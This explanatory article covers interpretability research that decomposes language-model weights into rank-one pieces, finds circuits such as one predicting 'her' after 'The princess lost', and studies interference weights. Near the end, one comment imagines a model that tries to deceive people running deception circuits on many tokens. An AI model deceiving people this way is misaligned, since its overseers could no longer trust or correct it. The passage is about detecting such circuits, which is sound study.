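Braun and colleagues tried this on very small networks. One computed 100 simple functions with 50 neurons, so each function used several neurons and each neuron helped compute several functions. The method found a component for each function. It also worked, though less cleanly, when they divided the neurons between two layers. A decomposition of the weights can therefore find overlapping groups of neurons that span layers, at least in a network designed to have them.

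The method was impractical for real models. Each component took as much memory as the whole network, and researchers had to guess $k$ in advance. It also chose components by their gradients, so, like SNIP, it handled saturating functions poorly.

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, addressed all three problems. They used much smaller components, each inside a single weight matrix. They trained small networks to predict how far one could ablate each component on a given input, instead of computing gradient scores and keeping a fixed number of components. They checked these predictions by ablating the supposedly unneeded components by random amounts.

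The new method also handled a three-layer network that the old one had failed on. But the two methods gave different results for the matrix through which the 50 neurons write their output. The old method split it into 100 components, while the new one found a single block that the network uses as a whole. Bushnaq and colleagues think the new answer is right and attribute the old one to a poor choice of $k$. They didn't know in advance which answer to expect, so this part of the test can't confirm either method.

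Chrisman, Bushnaq and Sharkey (*Identifying Sparsely Active Circuits Through Local Loss Landscape Decomposition*, 2025) split gradients instead of weights. They measured how the difference between two samples' outputs changes with each weight, then looked for a small set of directions that could reconstruct these gradients. In a toy network that compresses five inputs into two dimensions, they recovered the right five directions almost perfectly, but the reconstruction error was 19%, which they attribute to interference when several inputs are active together. Gradients describe small changes, so moving along one of these directions doesn't always switch a computation off cleanly.

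### Rank-one pieces

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, were the first to apply this approach to a full language model. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition, writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^{\top}$$

A rank-one piece reads one direction, $V_c$, and writes one direction, $U_c$. In a 768-by-768 matrix, 1,536 numbers define a piece, but the piece can contribute to all 589,824 weights.

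A tiny example shows how this differs from taking the weights one at a time:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} = \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}}_{A} + \underbrace{\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}}_{B}$$

Piece A reads the direction (1, 1), and piece B reads (1, −1). Suppose these are the only two inputs the model ever receives.

| What we delete | Output for input (1, 1) | Output for input (1, −1) |
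|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (4, 4) | (2, −2) |
| Piece A | (0, 0) | (2, −2) |
| Piece B | (4, 4) | (0, 0) |
| The top-left weight | (1, 4) | (−1, −2) |

Deleting a piece removes the response to one input and leaves the response to the other intact, while deleting the top-left weight damages both. The top-right weight is 1 because A contributes 2 and B contributes −1, so you can't tell either contribution from its size.

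The best way to split a matrix depends on its inputs. If the inputs were (1, 0) and (0, 1), the model would need both A and B every time, so making each column a separate piece would be better.

### How the adversarial method works

1. Write every matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces plus a remainder, and keep the remainder small. A matrix may have more pieces than rows or columns, which allows for superposition.
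2. Train a second network to give each piece a causal importance $g$, between 0 and 1, at every token. A piece with $g = 0$ should be unnecessary there.
3. Multiply each piece by a mask, $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $r$ is between 0 and 1. A piece with $g = 1$ always keeps its full strength, while one with $g = 0$ can have any strength from 0 to 1.
4. Choose the values of $r$ in two ways: at random, and with an optimiser that searches for the values that change the output most. This optimiser is the adversary.
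5. Adjust the pieces and their importances so that the output stays close to the original in both cases, with a penalty for high importances.

The first step provides faithfulness to the weights, and the penalty in the last step provides minimality. The masks enforce what the paper calls mechanistic faithfulness, which means that any set of pieces that includes all the important ones should be enough to reproduce the output.

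The rank-one form helps keep each piece simple, but a single piece could still do two unrelated jobs, such as one when its reading is strongly positive and another when it is strongly negative. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this, so they added a second penalty that is larger for one piece that is important half the time than for two pieces that are each important a quarter of the time.

The network that predicts importance uses the most resources of any part of the method. Its published dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly 19 times as many as the method decomposes in the model under study.

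### Why test the worst combination?

The table shows how the output changes when we remove two pieces with strengths $a$ and $b$, both 1 in the intact model. It covers the redundant and conjunctive arrangements described earlier and adds a pair that cancels.

| Arrangement | Remove $a$ | Remove $b$ | Remove both | Pieces the method must treat as important |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: $\min(1, a+b)$ | 0 | 0 | −1 | one of the two |
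| Conjunctive: $ab$ | −1 | −1 | −1 | both |
| Cancelling: $1 + a - b$ | −1 | +1 | 0 | both |

Ablating one piece at a time misses the redundant pair, as before, and ablating both pieces together misses the cancelling pair. The adversary can do either, so it exposes both mistakes, but it doesn't identify backups. Once the method treats one redundant piece as important, the output is 1 whatever the strength of the other, so the method can give the other an importance of zero.

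Random masks are too weak a test when there are many pieces. Suppose 500 supposedly unneeded pieces each add 0.01 to a logit and another 500 subtract 0.01 each. Removing one piece changes the logit by 0.01, and removing all 1,000 leaves it unchanged. Setting each piece to a random strength typically shifts the logit by about 0.09. An adversary that keeps every positive piece and removes every negative one shifts it by 5.

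The test can be too strict. In the same example, the 1,000 contributions might be noise from circuits the model isn't using, and an adversary that picks out the positive ones would make them look important. In the main evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore require the adversary to use the same values of $r$ for every text in a batch, so that it has to find flaws that recur. They haven't settled how much robustness a decomposition needs.

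### Results on a small language model

The model has four layers and 67 million weights, and the method decomposed the 28 million outside its embedding and unembedding matrices. About 10,000 of the 38,912 available pieces were still in use after training. On average, 205 of these had an importance above zero at each token.

When the model ran with only those pieces, its loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94. This difference is substantial, since the original model had reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training computation. With all the pieces at full strength the loss was 2.72, so most of the gap comes from removing pieces the method marks as unneeded.

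Robustness to the adversary was also limited. The KL divergence from the original predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of searching for harmful masks and 40.2 after 320 steps. A model that gave every token the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. A long enough search can therefore destroy the model's predictions by changing only the pieces that are supposed to be unnecessary.

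Bushnaq and colleagues compared their parts with transcoders by replacing all four MLP layers at once. For a given number of active parts, their method raised the loss less, whichever of three ways they used to count the parts. But they had trained their method to reproduce the model's final output and the transcoders to reproduce each layer's output. When they trained both on the same objective, their method no longer had a clear lead, though it still did better when the test differed from the training objective.

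Larger transcoders used more features, roughly in proportion to their size. But the adversarial method used 6,500 to 7,000 pieces whether it had half or four times as many available as in the main run. This count excludes pieces that were active less than once per million tokens. The stable count is encouraging, but it doesn't by itself show that the runs found the same pieces.

### Attention pieces that span several heads

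In the second layer, one head attends mostly to the previous token. Earlier circuit studies would usually assign this behaviour to that head. The decomposition instead attributes it to one piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix, each with weights in several heads. When Bushnaq and colleagues ablated the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended strongly to them. Ablating other query pieces made no noticeable difference.

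Another query piece in this layer responds to verbs such as "is" and "seems". It is strongly active in both "she is" and "there is", but usually affects the output only in "there is", because it needs a matching key piece. The two candidate key pieces respond to "it" and to words like "there". Because this interaction in a trained model is conjunctive, the query piece's activation alone would be a poor guide to its importance.

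These results support the claim that individual parameters are the wrong unit of analysis, and they also count against using attention heads as the unit. A list of important heads would include several involved in the previous-token behaviour, but it would not show that they share one mechanism.

### Predicting "her" after "The princess lost"

Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the smallest set of pieces that preserves this prediction. They did this once with all the other pieces removed, and once with the adversary choosing the other pieces' strengths.

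| | Search without the adversary | Search with the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Pieces in the circuit | 6 | 150 |
| Probability of "her" with only these pieces | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Probability when the adversary sets the other pieces | below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Four of the circuit's six pieces detect that "princess" is female and carry this information to the position of "lost" through attention in the last layer. The other two respond to the verb "lost" and promote pronouns. In the full model, ablating the last of the first four pieces changes the top prediction to "his", so a single piece can determine the answer. That piece is one direction across an entire attention matrix rather than a single weight.

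The six pieces leave out the pieces that suppress other predictions, yet they would score very well on the usual test of faithfulness because they predict "her" more confidently than the full model. The post announcing the work, also titled *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, argues that this casts doubt on circuits from most other search methods. The concern is fair for the 200-neuron grammar circuit in Llama, because that search also tested the circuit by ablating everything outside it at once.

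Some of the 150 pieces in the larger circuit may matter only in combinations of strengths that the adversary creates and the model never produces in normal use. The six pieces are enough to produce the word. The larger circuit comes closer to guaranteeing it but is incomplete, because the adversary still lowers the word's probability from 0.586 to 0.443.

A second circuit offers a small test of whether the effects of ablating separate parts add up. After "< u , v", the model predicts a closing ">" with a probability of 0.547. Ablating one MLP piece lowers this to 0.158, ablating another lowers it to 0.243, and ablating both lowers it to 0.046. The separate drops add up to 0.693, more than the whole original probability. Because probabilities can't fall below zero, log-odds, the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, are a better scale. In log-odds, the separate drops of 1.86 and 1.32 add up to 3.19, close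 to the joint drop of 3.22. The effects are almost exactly additive on this scale, even though the two pieces are in different layers and one feeds the other. Some apparent interactions therefore come from the scale of measurement.

### Editing a piece by hand

If a piece implements a mechanism, changing it should change the corresponding behaviour and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues chose a piece that responds to the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They replaced its writing direction with the one for the letter "o", so that the model would complete emoticons as surprised faces.

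The edit worked, but LoRA, a conventional training method that learns a small low-rank update to a matrix, did better when it had enough examples. With 947 examples, LoRA caused less unwanted change for the same effect, both near the emoticons and in other text. With ten examples, LoRA did better than the edit near the emoticons but worse elsewhere. The researchers acknowledge that they chose this task because the model had a few pieces devoted almost entirely to emoticons.

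*Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition*, a hackathon project, used the same decomposition to choose which pieces to train. Results improved when its author switched from training several pieces to training the one piece whose description mentioned only German. Both experiments suggest that the descriptions can help with targeted changes, but neither involved a behaviour as broad as refusing harmful requests.

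### How far the method reaches

Llama 3.1 8B is about 120 times larger than the model in these experiments. The post announcing the method calls it "more-or-less ready" for models people care about, but *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a September 2026 survey, says the method's scalability is still being evaluated. The limited robustness in a four-layer model supports the more cautious view.

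The pieces are also smaller than the mechanisms that motivated the approach. A fact spread over several layers would need many rank-one pieces, and someone would have to group them. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group pieces and found, for example, a group that responds to opening angle brackets and spans two attention layers. But they rarely used the groups and had not tuned the method carefully. The method groups pieces only if they tend to be important at the same token, so it can miss a circuit whose parts work at different positions.

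Their circuit diagrams still use gradients to measure the links between pieces. A diagram can therefore underestimate a link through a saturated attention head, even though the search for the pieces avoids this problem. The diagrams show how strongly one piece influences another on a particular prompt, but they don't show the function that connects them.

Mechanisms that are active almost all the time may also be a problem for the method. In the comments on the *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* post, one commenter suggests that a model trying to deceive people might use its circuits for deception on many tokens. A developer of the method replies that it can find such circuits, as it did with the previous-token pieces, but would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer that are all active on every token.

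### Large connections that do no useful work

Even if we find the right pieces, we still have to interpret the connections between them. Turner, Wu and Batson studied this problem in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (August 2026), using a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million weights. They calculated the strength of all of the roughly 331 million direct connections between its tokens, positions, transcoder features and logits, which they call virtual weights. Because these connections all pass through a residual stream with only 256 entries, they can't all be set independently, and training a useful one can create others as a side effect. Interference weights are connections that are irrelevant or harmful to the model's predictions.

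Turner and colleagues score each connection in two ways. Its effectiveness is an estimate of how much the model's output probabilities would change without it. For a connection of strength $w$ to the logit of token $j$,

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\bigl[s^2\, p_j (1-p_j)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, $p_j$ is the probability of the token, and $\mathbb{E}$ is an average over the text. Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when they ablate the connection, so a negative value means that the connection does harm.

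Suppose two connections start from the same source, which has an activation of 1. The first has a strength of 4 and promotes a token whose probability is always 0.0001. The second has a strength of 1 and promotes a token with a probability of 0.3. While the source is active, the first connection has an effectiveness of 0.0008 and the second has an effectiveness of 0.105. The weaker connection affects the output about 130 times as much because a push towards a very unlikely token hardly changes any probabilities.

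The same thing happens in the trained model. To complete "ACETYLCHOLINE", it has to predict "E" after "IN". The strongest direct connection from "IN" promotes "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. This connection is slightly harmful whenever it has an effect, and it is about a thousand times less effective than the best connections from the same token. Ranking the connections by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, and both are plausible next tokens.

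The largest connections are sometimes helpful. For a feature that responds to Chinese text, for example, they promote parts of Chinese characters. But size alone doesn't show whether the largest connections are helpful or misleading, which is another reason not to rank connections by magnitude.

The study also found a cancelling pair like the one in the table above. Some of the strongest direct connections to a feature that detects line breaks come from token positions, but a second route, through attention, carries almost exactly the opposite signal, so the two together add a nearly constant amount. Interpreting either route alone would give the wrong account of the feature. The direct connections, for example, would suggest that it depends on position.

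Scoring each connection separately worked well for pruning. Removing the 70% of connections with the lowest effectiveness raised the loss by only about 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The most effective connections were overwhelmingly helpful, but helpful and harmful ones were mixed in the middle of the ranking. These connections are virtual weights, and deleting one doesn't correspond to deleting any single weight in the model, so the results don't directly validate scores such as Wanda and SNIP.

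Removing the interference still left too many connections for a person to read. In a sample of 7,765 connections, nearly half were helpful on average. Turner and colleagues estimate that keeping 2.43% of all connections, or about eight million, would preserve 90% of the total helpfulness. That is almost three times the number of weights in the original model, and the estimate ignores interactions that appear when many connections are removed together. They suspect that better units would help more than a better score. They also expect similar interference in the connections between rank-one pieces, so a good decomposition of the weights would still require testing which connections matter.
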